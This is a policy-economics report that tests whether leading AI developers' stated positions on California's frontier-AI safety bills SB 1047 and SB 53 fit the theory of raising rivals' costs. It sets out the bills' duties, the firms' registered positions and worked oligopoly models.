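# Do AI developers' positions on California's SB 1047 and SB 53 fit the theory of raising rivals' costs?

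## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and where did the developers stand?

SB 1047 and SB 53 are California Senate bills on the safety of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53, a much narrower measure, exactly one year later.

Some economists hold that a large firm may welcome costly regulation because the rules raise its competitors' costs by more than its own, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. Critics of AI regulation have suspected the leading AI developers of this strategy. Most of those companies publicly stated their views on the specific rules in SB 1047 and SB 53, and these statements offer a way to check the suspicion.

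### Frontier models, training compute and open weights

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as the models behind ChatGPT, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so both bills used a quantity that companies can count, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. Both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Under SB 1047, a covered model was one that passed this threshold and took more than $100 million of computing to train. SB 53 added a revenue test for its heaviest duties.

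Engineers' rule of thumb is that training takes roughly six operations per model parameter for each fragment of text (a "token") that the model processes. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or about 10^26. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need nearly four months to train it. In June 2024, models of this size did not yet publicly exist, according to a letter from Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored SB 1047, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024).

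A model's parameters are also called weights, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models to themselves and sell access. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and modify its weights. A developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Meta had counted 20 million downloads by that August.

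### SB 1047, February to September 2024

SB 1047 was introduced on 7 February 2024 and first passed the state Senate on 21 May, by 32 votes to 1 (Bustamante, 2024, *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*). Its full title was the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. In outline, it would have required the developer of a covered model to write and follow a safety framework (a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, which the bill called a safety and security protocol) and to assess the model before releasing it.

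The bill then went to the Assembly, where it at first became stricter in some respects. In June, the privacy committee's amendments removed an exemption that would have let developers certify, before training began, that a model would be harmless. They also required outside audits from 2028. The committee's staff still wrote that the bill's requirements "are not onerous".

On August 15, Wiener amended the bill substantially in the opposite direction, in response to industry advice, according to Bustamante. Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* lists the main changes. The amendments removed the criminal penalties and the Frontier Model Division, a planned regulator. They also lowered the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" of safety to "reasonable care" and stopped the attorney general from seeking civil penalties before a harm had occurred. TechRepublic's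 *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* explains that the bill kept part of the planned oversight, a Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency.

Accounts of where the changes came from differ but are compatible. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) describes a revision meant to appease technology companies and based partly on Anthropic's suggestions. Wiener told KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, that the changes were meant largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and the governor while the state faced a large budget deficit. Anthropic's part in the amendments is well documented.

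The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate gave final approval the next day by 30 to 9. Both majorities were well short of May's near-unanimity. By then more than 150 organisations and individuals had opposed the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally cited in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. The tally measures mobilisation and is weak evidence of public opinion. Researchers also disagreed about the bill. Goldman's (2024) *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, among the supporters, and Andrew Ng and Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun among the critics.

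Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill targeted only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" when a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

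He did not rely on two other objections that were circulating at the time. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". The message is a public justification, though, so it may not include everything that influenced his decision.

### The working group and SB 53, September 2024 to January 2026

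After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to propose a better-grounded alternative. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill (CalMatters, 2024). The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June.

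The report endorsed no particular bill. It argued for a "trust, but verify" approach in which developers disclose how they manage risk, report serious incidents, and leave employees free to raise concerns. It also warned against using generic company properties to decide which companies to regulate because, it said, small firms such as the Chinese company DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

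By then SB 53 already existed as a smaller bill that protected whistleblowers at AI companies and laid plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he added the transparency rules on 9 July 2025, drawing on the working group's recommendations. Shortly before, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have stopped states from regulating AI, an attempt at preemption (the overriding of state laws by a federal one).

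The state Senate approved SB 53 by 37 to 0 on 28 May 2025, six weeks before the transparency rules were added, so the unanimous vote does not show what senators thought of those rules. Further amendments on 5 September narrowed the bill, including by dropping compulsory audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill by 45 to 7 on 12 September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The Senate accepted the Assembly's version, and Newsom signed it on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

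### What a registered position means

An organisation can register a position on a California bill with the committee that hears it, and some do so in person. In a hearing transcript on CalMatters' site, the committee's chair asks speakers for their name, affiliation and position, and invites anyone with more to say to send a letter. Committee staff list the positions at the end of their written analysis.

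Several labels fall between support and opposition, and their meanings come more from usage than from any formal definition. An organisation that registers "support if amended" does not yet back the bill but would after certain changes. "Oppose unless amended" means that the organisation opposes the bill as written but says which changes would end its opposition. "Concerns" is a milder label for an organisation that criticises parts of the bill without formally asking legislators to reject it.

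Such conditions can have a real effect. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, opposed a pesticide bill until amendments of 26 June 2024 narrowed the bill's scope, then withdrew its opposition and recorded itself as neutral, according to its year-end report on legislation (CalChamber, 2024).

The lists also go out of date quickly. The Senate's analysts, who had checked their list for SB 53 on 9 September 2025, listed the chamber and the trade association TechNet as opponents and did not list Anthropic. The Assembly committee's analysis for a hearing two days later lists both associations under "oppose unless amended" and Anthropic as a supporter. The committee's staff cautioned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

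### The developers' positions

Google, Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed SB 1047, and news reports tended to group them together as opponents. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters that Google and Meta sent lawmakers criticising the bill, and OpenAI declared its opposition in August. The companies' formal positions were less uniform. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis listed Google under "oppose unless amended" and Meta under "concerns". Of the large technology companies that Transformer names from that list, only IBM opposed the bill outright.

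Anthropic's position changed as the bill was amended. In a letter of 23 July 2024, it offered support if the legislature amended the bill. After the August amendments, it wrote to Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this. Journalists accurately called the letter cautious support, though it was not a full endorsement. Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, filed nothing comparable but wrote on his social network X that California should "probably" pass the bill.

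| Developer | SB 1047 (vetoed 29 September 2024) | SB 53 (signed 29 September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, by public letter, August 2024 | No registered position; letter to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and European ones, August 2025; request for a stricter law, August 2026 |
| Google | Registered "oppose unless amended", July 2024 | No registered position |
| Meta | Registered "concerns", July 2024; also wrote to lawmakers against the bill | No registered position; called the bill a step in the right direction after it passed, September 2025 |
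| Microsoft | Told KQED that it had taken no position, August 2024 | No registered position |
| Anthropic | "Support if amended", 23 July 2024; letter to Newsom judging that benefits likely outweighed costs, August 2024 | Registered support, by 11 September 2025 |
| Elon Musk / xAI | Musk in favour, by a post on X, 26 August 2024 | No registered position (xAI) |

For SB 53, "no registered position" means that the company appears in neither of the two lists of September 2025, not that it was indifferent. Most large developers also act through trade associations, several of which opposed both bills, including TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress. Transformer found in 2024 that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against SB 1047 themselves or members of a group that was. But membership is weak evidence of a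 company's own position, since Anthropic was by then negotiating over the bill's text and later judged it worth having. The table therefore omits the associations and records only what each developer, or Musk in person, put forward.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though they were among the large developers that critics said it would benefit most. The Chamber of Progress told legislators that the bill would entrench the biggest incumbents. According to Transformer, the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator portrayed it as the market leaders' ploy to keep competitors out.

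## What does the theory of raising rivals' costs predict?

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry, or part of it, instead of the public. The theory of raising rivals' costs is narrower. Its models show when a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs as well as its rivals'.

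### One large firm and many small ones

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm cuts its prices to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the losses later. The largest seller loses the most money while prices are low, and may never recover it. Raising rivals' costs avoids both problems. A competitor with higher costs soon produces less, so the instigator can immediately raise its price or take market share, even if no rival leaves the market. The strategy may also cost the instigator almost nothing, as in the paper's example of a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals.

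The model has one dominant firm and a "competitive fringe" of firms, each too small to influence the price. A fringe firm expands until its marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, equals the market price. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers and chooses the output that maximizes its profit.

Suppose a new regulation raises everyone's costs. The fringe supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. Its average cost (total cost divided by output) also rises. Salop and Scheffman show that the dominant firm gains if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does.

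How far the price rises depends on three quantities:

- s is the dominant firm's market share, so the fringe supplies the remaining 1 − s.
- e is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by one per cent.
- f is the elasticity of fringe supply, the percentage by which the fringe expands when the price rises by one per cent and its costs stay the same.

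Let M be the increase in the fringe's marginal cost and P the resulting increase in the price, both small, with the dominant firm's output held constant. Fringe firms receive P more for each unit, but the last unit costs them M more, so they cut output in proportion to M − P. As a share of the whole market, this cut is proportional to (1 − s)f(M − P). Buyers cut their purchases in proportion to eP. Since the dominant firm's output has not changed, the two cuts must be equal:

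(1 − s)f(M − P) = eP

Solving for the price increase gives:

P = M / (1 + e/((1 − s)f))

The dominant firm gains if P is larger than A, the increase in its own average cost. The condition is therefore:

M / A > 1 + e/((1 − s)f)

If a dominant firm has 60% of the market, the demand elasticity is 1 and the fringe supply elasticity is 2, then (1 − s)f is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and the right-hand side is 1 + 1/0.8 = 2.25. A regulation that adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost must therefore add more than $2.25 to the fringe's marginal cost for the dominant firm to profit.

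The threshold depends heavily on market conditions. If buyers purchase the same amount at any price, e is zero and the threshold falls to 1, so the dominant firm profits from any cost advantage. If the dominant firm holds 90% of the market instead of 60%, the threshold rises to 6. A fringe with a tenth of the market has little influence on the price, so raising its costs does little for the dominant firm. In this model, a firm that already dominates has less to gain from burdening small competitors than a firm that faces substantial ones.

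Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, generalise the result and treat it as only a sufficient condition, since a dominant firm that fails the test at its original output may still profit by choosing a different output. The test compares the rivals' marginal cost with the dominant firm's average cost. A one-off compliance cost raises the dominant firm's average cost but leaves a surviving rival's marginal cost unchanged, so in this model it helps the dominant firm only if it drives some fringe firms out or keeps new ones from entering.

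### Who would bid for a rule, and who would fight it?

A firm that would profit from a regulation still has to get it adopted. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) treats lobbying as a kind of auction. Firms bid by spending money, or credibly threatening to spend it, on lobbying, litigation, commissioned reports and campaign contributions. Firms that expect to lose from the rule will spend up to the amount of their losses to stop it, so the firms that want it must consider how much it would harm their opponents.

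In the paper's example, supporters of regulation choose between two rules. The first would bring them 100 and cost their opponents 80, while the second would bring them 90 and cost their opponents 50. If the supporters can win just by threatening to outspend their opponents, they prefer the first rule. If they have to spend as much as their opponents stand to lose, they prefer the second, because it leaves them 40 and the first leaves them 20. A shrewd lobbyist may therefore ask for a less damaging rule than the harshest one available.

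By the same logic, potential entrants are the cheapest rivals to exclude. An established company has already paid for its plant or research and cannot recover that money by leaving, so it loses from being forced out as long as its revenue exceeds its running costs. A company that has not yet entered still has to make those investments, so it loses less if a rule keeps it out and will spend less to defeat the rule. Yet a unit of output from a newcomer harms the firms already in the market as much as one from an old competitor. Salop and colleagues call excluding newcomers a "better buy".

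Lobbying records are difficult to use as evidence because the ideal victim of raising rivals' costs is a company that does not yet exist and so cannot lobby. Existing small firms face a free-rider problem, since each would benefit from a successful campaign against a rule whether or not it contributed. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that the rule would not harm them. Trade associations and startup investors are better placed to object on their behalf.

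A cost increase can also benefit a whole industry. The cost of the most expensive units needed to meet demand sets the market price, so a rule that raises the cost of those units raises the price of every unit. Suppose customers will buy 100 units at any price. Modern plants supply 80 of them at a cost of $5 each, and old plants supply the other 20 at $10 each, so the market price is $10. A regulation then adds 50 cents per unit at the modern plants and $2 at the old ones, which raises the price to $12. If every company owns both kinds of plant in the same proportion, each company's average cost rises by 80 cents while the price rises by $2. Every company gains an average of $1.20 per unit at its customers' expense.

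Salop and colleagues explain that a costly rule can substitute for a cartel. Competing firms would all earn more if they jointly produced less, but they cannot enforce such an agreement. A rule that raises their costs can reduce their output instead. A single dominant firm already controls its own output, so it cannot gain from a rule that raises only its own costs.

The 1984 paper also proposes a test for rent-seeking, which means pursuing profit through government favours instead of through better or cheaper products. If a regulation is not a plausible way of raising rivals' costs and so securing monopoly profits, "the rent seeking explanation can be ruled out". The test can rule out rent-seeking but can't prove it. It also doesn't show whether a rule is good policy, because a regulation can protect the public and enrich some producers at once, or do neither. Evidence that a company would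 profit from a rule shows that it had a motive, but not that the motive decided its position.

The auction is also a simplification, because Salop and colleagues assume that consumers take no part and that lawmakers passively respond to the bids. SB 1047's author had his own views, and a youth organisation was one of its co-sponsors. So the paper is more useful for working out what each company stood to gain or lose than for predicting whether the bill would pass.

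### When compliance is a fixed cost

Much of the work of complying with an AI safety law is writing plans, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The costs of this work are largely fixed, meaning that they do not depend on how much the developer sells. In *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, Hviid and Olczak (2015) observe that compliance costs are typically fixed and ask when a firm would want everyone's fixed costs to rise, including its own.

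The theory predicts that a higher fixed cost reduces competition by driving firms out of the market. The cost does not change how much a firm wants to produce or what price it charges, as long as it stays in business. Once the cost eliminates its profit, the firm leaves, and the remaining firms divide its customers and face less competition.

For example, suppose the market price is 12 minus the total quantity sold, an extra unit costs nothing to produce, and each firm chooses its output given what the others produce. With n identical firms, each sells 12/(n + 1) units at a price of 12/(n + 1), so its gross profit, before fixed costs, is (12/(n + 1))^2. A single firm earns 36, two firms earn 16 each, three earn 9 each and four earn 5.76 each. If the fixed cost is 6, three firms can survive, but a fourth would lose money. The table shows what happens as the fixed cost rises, assuming that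 a firm leaves when it can only break even and that the others stay.

| Fixed cost per firm | Firms that stay | Market price | Net profit of each remaining firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 13 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

A rule that raises the fixed cost from 6 to 7 lowers all three firms' profits, so none of them has a commercial reason to want it. A rule that raises it to 9 pushes one firm out, and the two survivors each net 7 instead of 3, even though they pay the full cost. At 13, the higher cost cancels the gain from losing a competitor, and the survivors each net 3 again. At 16, a second firm leaves and the last one has a monopoly.

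Hviid and Olczak prove a general version of this result, which holds whenever each additional competitor reduces profit per firm by less than the previous one did, as in the example, where profit falls from 36 to 16 to 9 to 5.76. They show that most standard models of competition among a few firms have this property. A firm that stays in the market can then profit from a cost increase just large enough to drive out one rival, even if its own fixed costs rise as much as its rivals' or more, and even if it is the less efficient producer. They also show that rivals may leave at a lower level of costs than in the table if they expect the instigator to expand.

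The condition about staying in the market is important because the firms in the example are identical, so any of them could be the one that leaves. A company would need good reason to believe that it would stay. Size and wealth provide such a reason, because an expense that ruins a startup may be trivial for a company with billions in revenue.

An exemption for small firms removes this advantage. In the earlier example of three firms with a fixed cost of 6, suppose a rule costs 2 but exempts the third firm. The covered firms now have fixed costs of 8 and net 1 each, while the exempt firm still nets 3. No firm leaves the market, so the covered firms pay for the rule and gain nothing. If the rule costs 3, the covered firms can no longer make a profit, and the exempt firm benefits when one of them leaves. Self-interest should therefore lead large firms to oppose such a rule or ask for the exemption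 to be removed.

### A documented case: coal in the 1950s

The classic example comes from American coal mining. Williamson's *Wage Rates as a Barrier to Entry* (1968) analysed *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, a dispute that reached the Supreme Court in 1965. The trustees of the miners' welfare fund had sued a small coal company, Phillips Brothers, for about $55,000 in unpaid contributions. The company responded that the contributions were part of a scheme to destroy businesses like itself.

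The U.S. Supreme Court summarised the allegations that the union and the large mining companies had agreed overproduction was the industry's main problem and eliminating the smaller producers was the solution. The union would stop trying to limit working hours and would accept the rapid mechanisation of the mines. In return, it would get higher wages as productivity rose, and it would demand the same wages from every operator, whether or not they had mechanised or could afford to pay.

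The alleged plan fits the theory closely. Suppose a mechanised mine needs one hour of labour per ton and a less mechanised one needs two. A wage increase of $1 an hour then adds $1 to the cost of a ton at the first mine and $2 at the second. Salop and Scheffman cite Williamson's analysis that the industry-wide contract raised costs more for the labour-intensive fringe firms than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

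The companies and the union also jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for firms that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. This made it harder for small mines to compete for the Authority's longer-term contracts.

The courts reached mixed conclusions about whether the conspiracy existed. A jury found for Phillips Brothers, but the Supreme Court overturned the judgment because of errors in the trial. It also held that such an agreement, if proved, would not be exempt from antitrust law. At the retrial, *Lewis v. Pennington* (1966) in the Eastern District of Tennessee, the judge found for the union because the small companies had not provided "clear proof". In *South-East Coal Company v. Consolidation Coal Company* (1970), which concerned a similar alleged conspiracy, the Sixth Circuit upheld a jury verdict of $2.4 million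 for another small producer, which the law tripled to $7.2 million. That verdict does not establish that the large companies' prices rose by more than their average costs, as the theory requires.

The Supreme Court also held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even if they are meant to eliminate competition. Lobbying for a law in order to hurt rivals is therefore not an antitrust offence, and courts rarely need to establish a company's motives for it. Outsiders have to infer those motives from what the company asked for and what it stood to gain.

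The economist Sharon Oster described a case closer to ordinary lobbying in a 1982 article. According to Hviid and Olczak, she was the first to formalise the strategic use of regulation, and her example was American makers of brand-name drugs, which lobbied in the 1970s for rules that would disadvantage producers of cheaper generics.

### The main criticism: too many false positives

In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman, one of the theory's inventors, and Higgins defend its logic but argue that its predictions are ambiguous and that economists have found little evidence for it in private markets. Depending on the details, a strategy that raises rivals' costs may raise or lower the market price, and may even increase the rivals' profits.

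A further difficulty is that ordinary competition also hurts rivals. A company that builds a better product or spends more on research may force others to spend heavily to match it. Harm to rivals therefore cannot show that a firm set out to exclude them, and Scheffman and Higgins regard the large number of false positives as the theory's great weakness in practice.

Scheffman had met the problem early on, as an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, one of the US antitrust authorities. Its staff suspected that the major oil companies were buying too much crude oil in order to squeeze independent petrol sellers. The companies may well have had that motive, as their documents contained hints of plans to shut the independents out. But the independents were gaining market share, largely because the major companies were selling them more petrol.

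Other economists were more critical. In a working paper for the same agency, Coate and Kleit accept that the theory is valid but consider its practical uses "extremely limited", after finding that the facts of two well-known cases did not meet its requirements. Boudreaux, in *Turning Back the Antitrust Clock*, argues that the theory's proponents overlook how the victims can respond. If one juice maker tries to buy up all the best oranges, the others can bid for them too.

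These objections are weaker when a company uses a law to raise its rivals' costs. Boudreaux's argument concerns private contracts, and a company cannot escape a statute in force by outbidding a competitor. It can only fight the bill before it passes, and Salop and colleagues modelled that contest. Scheffman and Higgins make an exception for the use of government to exclude competitors. They find credible evidence of this practice and recommend more scrutiny of it. However, support for a rule that happens to hurt competitors can still be mistaken for an attempt to raise their costs. A company may support the rule because it thinks the rule is right, or because it expects something stricter otherwise.

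### How the accusation reached AI

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to withdraw a developer's licence if it did not meet safety standards. Heads of leading companies rarely ask for licensing in their own industry, and critics quickly suggested that OpenAI wanted to keep competitors out of the market.

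The theory makes the suspicion reasonable. A licence is a fixed cost that a company must pay before it can sell anything, and it falls on newcomers, which Salop and colleagues identified as the cheapest rivals to target. But Altman also told the senators that new rules should not hold back small companies, open-source developers and researchers working at a smaller scale. A licence required only above a high capability threshold would have exempted most startups, at least until they grew.

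The accusation spread during 2023. In October, Yann LeCun of Meta accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. That month, Andrew Ng argued that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source models.

This report examines the thesis that leading AI developers favour costly safety rules because the rules burden their rivals more. The thesis has two versions, which differ in who the rivals are.

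In the startup version, the intended victims are small companies and new entrants. This is the usual accusation, and it fits both the model of a dominant firm with a fringe and the fixed-cost model in which the weakest firm leaves. It requires the rule to apply to small companies, either now or when they try to grow. A threshold based on computing power or revenue, like those in the two California bills, therefore weakens the startup version.

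In the peer version, a developer targets equally large competitors that spend less on safety. If one developer already tests its models thoroughly and publishes its safety plans, and its competitors do not, a law requiring these practices costs that developer little and forces its competitors to adopt them. Exemptions for startups do not affect this strategy, because the targets are far too large to qualify.

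The peer version is weaker when a rule raises only fixed costs, because large developers are unlikely to leave the market over a compliance expense. If none leave, their higher fixed costs do not increase the supporter's sales or prices. To profit, the supporter needs a rule that raises its rivals' marginal costs or delays their products.

In the same market as before, three firms with no marginal cost each have a gross profit of 9. If a rule adds 1 to the marginal cost of two of them, the price rises from 3 to 3.5. The third firm's gross profit rises to 12.25, and that of each burdened firm falls to 6.25. The third firm would still gain if its own marginal cost also rose by less than two thirds. If all three marginal costs rise by 1, every firm's gross profit falls. A duty to screen each customer's requests for dangerous uses would raise marginal cost, whereas a duty to publish a safety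 plan would not.

The bidding model also implies that peers will fight hard, because they have large investments to protect and the money to defend them. A developer that sincerely believes in safety testing, and already pays for it, would want its competitors to do the same, so its position on a bill could look just like that of a company pursuing the peer strategy.

### Five predictions

If the thesis is right, the developers' behaviour should show the following patterns. Some of them apply to only one of the two versions.

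1. The largest firms support the rule. In the startup version this should hold for the leading developers generally, since they can all afford compliance better than a small company can. In the peer version only those large firms that already do most of what the rule requires should support it.

2. Support grows as the rule weighs more heavily on rivals. What counts is the gap between the supporter's costs and those of its rivals, not the total cost. If lawmakers weaken a bill so that it burdens nobody very much, the supporter has less to gain and its enthusiasm should fade. A firm that opposes a strict bill and accepts a light one behaves more like a company that wants to keep its own costs down.

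3. Supporters resist exemptions for small firms. This follows from the startup version, because an exemption spares the intended victims and may leave the large firms worse off than before. The peer version implies no such resistance. A company that is targeting its peers might even welcome an exemption, which would reduce the number of opponents at no cost to itself.

4. Supporters' amendments widen the cost gap. A company that asks for changes should try to cut its own costs by more than its rivals', or to add duties that it already fulfils and they do not. Amendments that lighten the burden on everyone equally, or that mainly help competitors, count against the thesis.

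5. The intended victims oppose the rule. In the startup version the opposition should come from small developers and, since many of the victims do not yet exist, from the investors and associations that speak for them. In the peer version it should come from large developers that spend less on safety. Opposition alone proves little, because companies often resist rules that cost them money, whoever proposed them. It supports the thesis only if the rule burdens the opponents more than it burdens its supporters.

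## Which companies would the two bills have burdened?

A rule can raise a rival's costs only if it applies to that rival or to a company the rival depends on. Among AI developers, both bills applied directly only to those that trained very large models. SB 1047 also applied to the cloud companies that supplied the computing. Most AI startups had no duties under either bill. Costs might still have risen for startups that build on other companies' models, newcomers with enough money to train a very large model, developers that release open weights, and large developers with weaker safety programmes than their competitors.

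### SB 1047 as first drafted

An early version of SB 1047 would have covered more models than the bill Newsom vetoed, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis. It applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks, however little its training had cost. AI developers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with less computing, so the benchmark test could eventually have covered much smaller companies.

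Before training such a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, such as making it much easier to build a weapon of mass destruction. If it could, it certified this under penalty of perjury and avoided most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to secure the model against misuse, build the means to shut it down, write and follow a safety framework, and test the model after training. Capabilities counted even if they appeared only after outside experts had modified the model. Open-weight developers would have found it especially hard to sign the certificate, because they cannot control who modifies their models. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed the certificates, and the first printed version of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* also let the office charge fees.

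Companies that sell computing power would have had two further duties. Operators of large clusters would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer that used enough computing to train a covered model. They would also have had to publish uniform prices, as would developers that sold access to covered models. The pricing rule would, if anything, have helped small developers, because a cloud company that had invested in one AI developer could not have quietly charged that developer less than its competitors for the same quantity and quality of computing. Wiener's press release listed the rule alongside a public computing cluster open to startups and a council to support open-source AI. The legislature dropped the pricing rule before it passed the bill.

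### SB 1047 as passed

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), had no benchmark test. It kept the 10^26 threshold for new models and added the $100 million minimum, calculated at average cloud prices. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. State regulators were to update the computing thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts could change only with inflation.

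The table compares the duties in the two bills, grouped by the main kind of cost they create. Liability risk here means the expected cost of penalties, damages and court orders.

| Duty | SB 1047, March 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53, as signed | Main kind of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required unless the developer certified the model as safe | Required before training; redacted copy made public | Public; large frontier developers only | Fixed |
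| Outside audits | None required | Yearly from 2026 | None | Fixed |
| Shutdown capability | Required unless the developer certified the model as safe | Required for models the developer controls | None | Fixed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Fixed |
| Whistleblower rules | No retaliation | No retaliation; anonymous internal channel; contractors included | No retaliation against staff who manage serious risks; anonymous channel at large frontier developers | Fixed |
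| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | None | Marginal, but small |
| Uniform pricing | Required | None | None | Limit on prices |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | None | Liability risk and delay |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of development cost excluding labour, then 30% | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation; large frontier developers only | Liability risk |

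Most of the duties create fixed costs, which can benefit the companies that pay them only by pushing a competitor out or keeping one from entering. It is uncertain how much compliance would have cost, and Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, calls cost estimates for AI laws "notoriously unreliable". The article's American benchmarks come from California's consumer privacy rules and federal regulations under President Biden's executive order on AI, not from SB 1047 or SB 53.

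Hypothetically, if compliance took 20 specialists at $500,000 a year each, it would cost $10 million a year. That is 10% of the $100 million computing bill for the cheapest model SB 1047 covered, and 1% of the bill for a model that costs $1 billion to train. A newcomer would notice the expense, but it would probably not stop a company that could already spend $100 million on computing for a single model.

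Few of the duties raised marginal cost. Checking cloud customers takes some work for each large one, but the rule applied only to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which few companies own. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size could train a covered model in under 12 days. Developers also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place before releasing a model. Doing this by screening every request would have raised a developer's marginal cost.

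Liability was potentially the largest cost. A developer could not release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified copy, would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty based on the cost of the computing used to train the model. The maximum was 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for a later one, or $100 million and $300 million if the computing cost $1 billion. The developer could also have to pay damages.

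The August amendments therefore still allowed some enforcement before any harm occurred. An imminent threat was enough for a penalty, and the attorney general could seek court orders even if there had been no harm.

Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether the developer's safety framework was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers with similarly powerful models. A developer that improved its own safety programme could thus have increased the legal risk of competitors that did not. The comparison would not have settled a case by itself, but no other provision in either bill comes as close to a mechanism for raising peers' costs.

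### Would startups have had to comply?

Wiener (2024) wrote to the bill's leading critics among investors, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, on 1 July that SB 1047 would cover "only large labs, not startups" (*Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*). Andreessen Horowitz replied in *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 2 August, that startups would have to comply because the thresholds were arbitrary and would shift. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, so it had a financial interest in the question and some knowledge of it. Its letter concerned the July version of the bill, and amendments later in August met several of its objections.

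The $100 million threshold applied to the cost of computing for a single model. Andreessen Horowitz called it largely meaningless because several of its startups had each raised well over that amount to train models, but a company can raise far more than it spends on any one training run. Wiener's claim was also too broad, since the bill did not exempt startups as such. A two-year-old company that spent $150 million on computing for one very large model would have had the same duties as Google.

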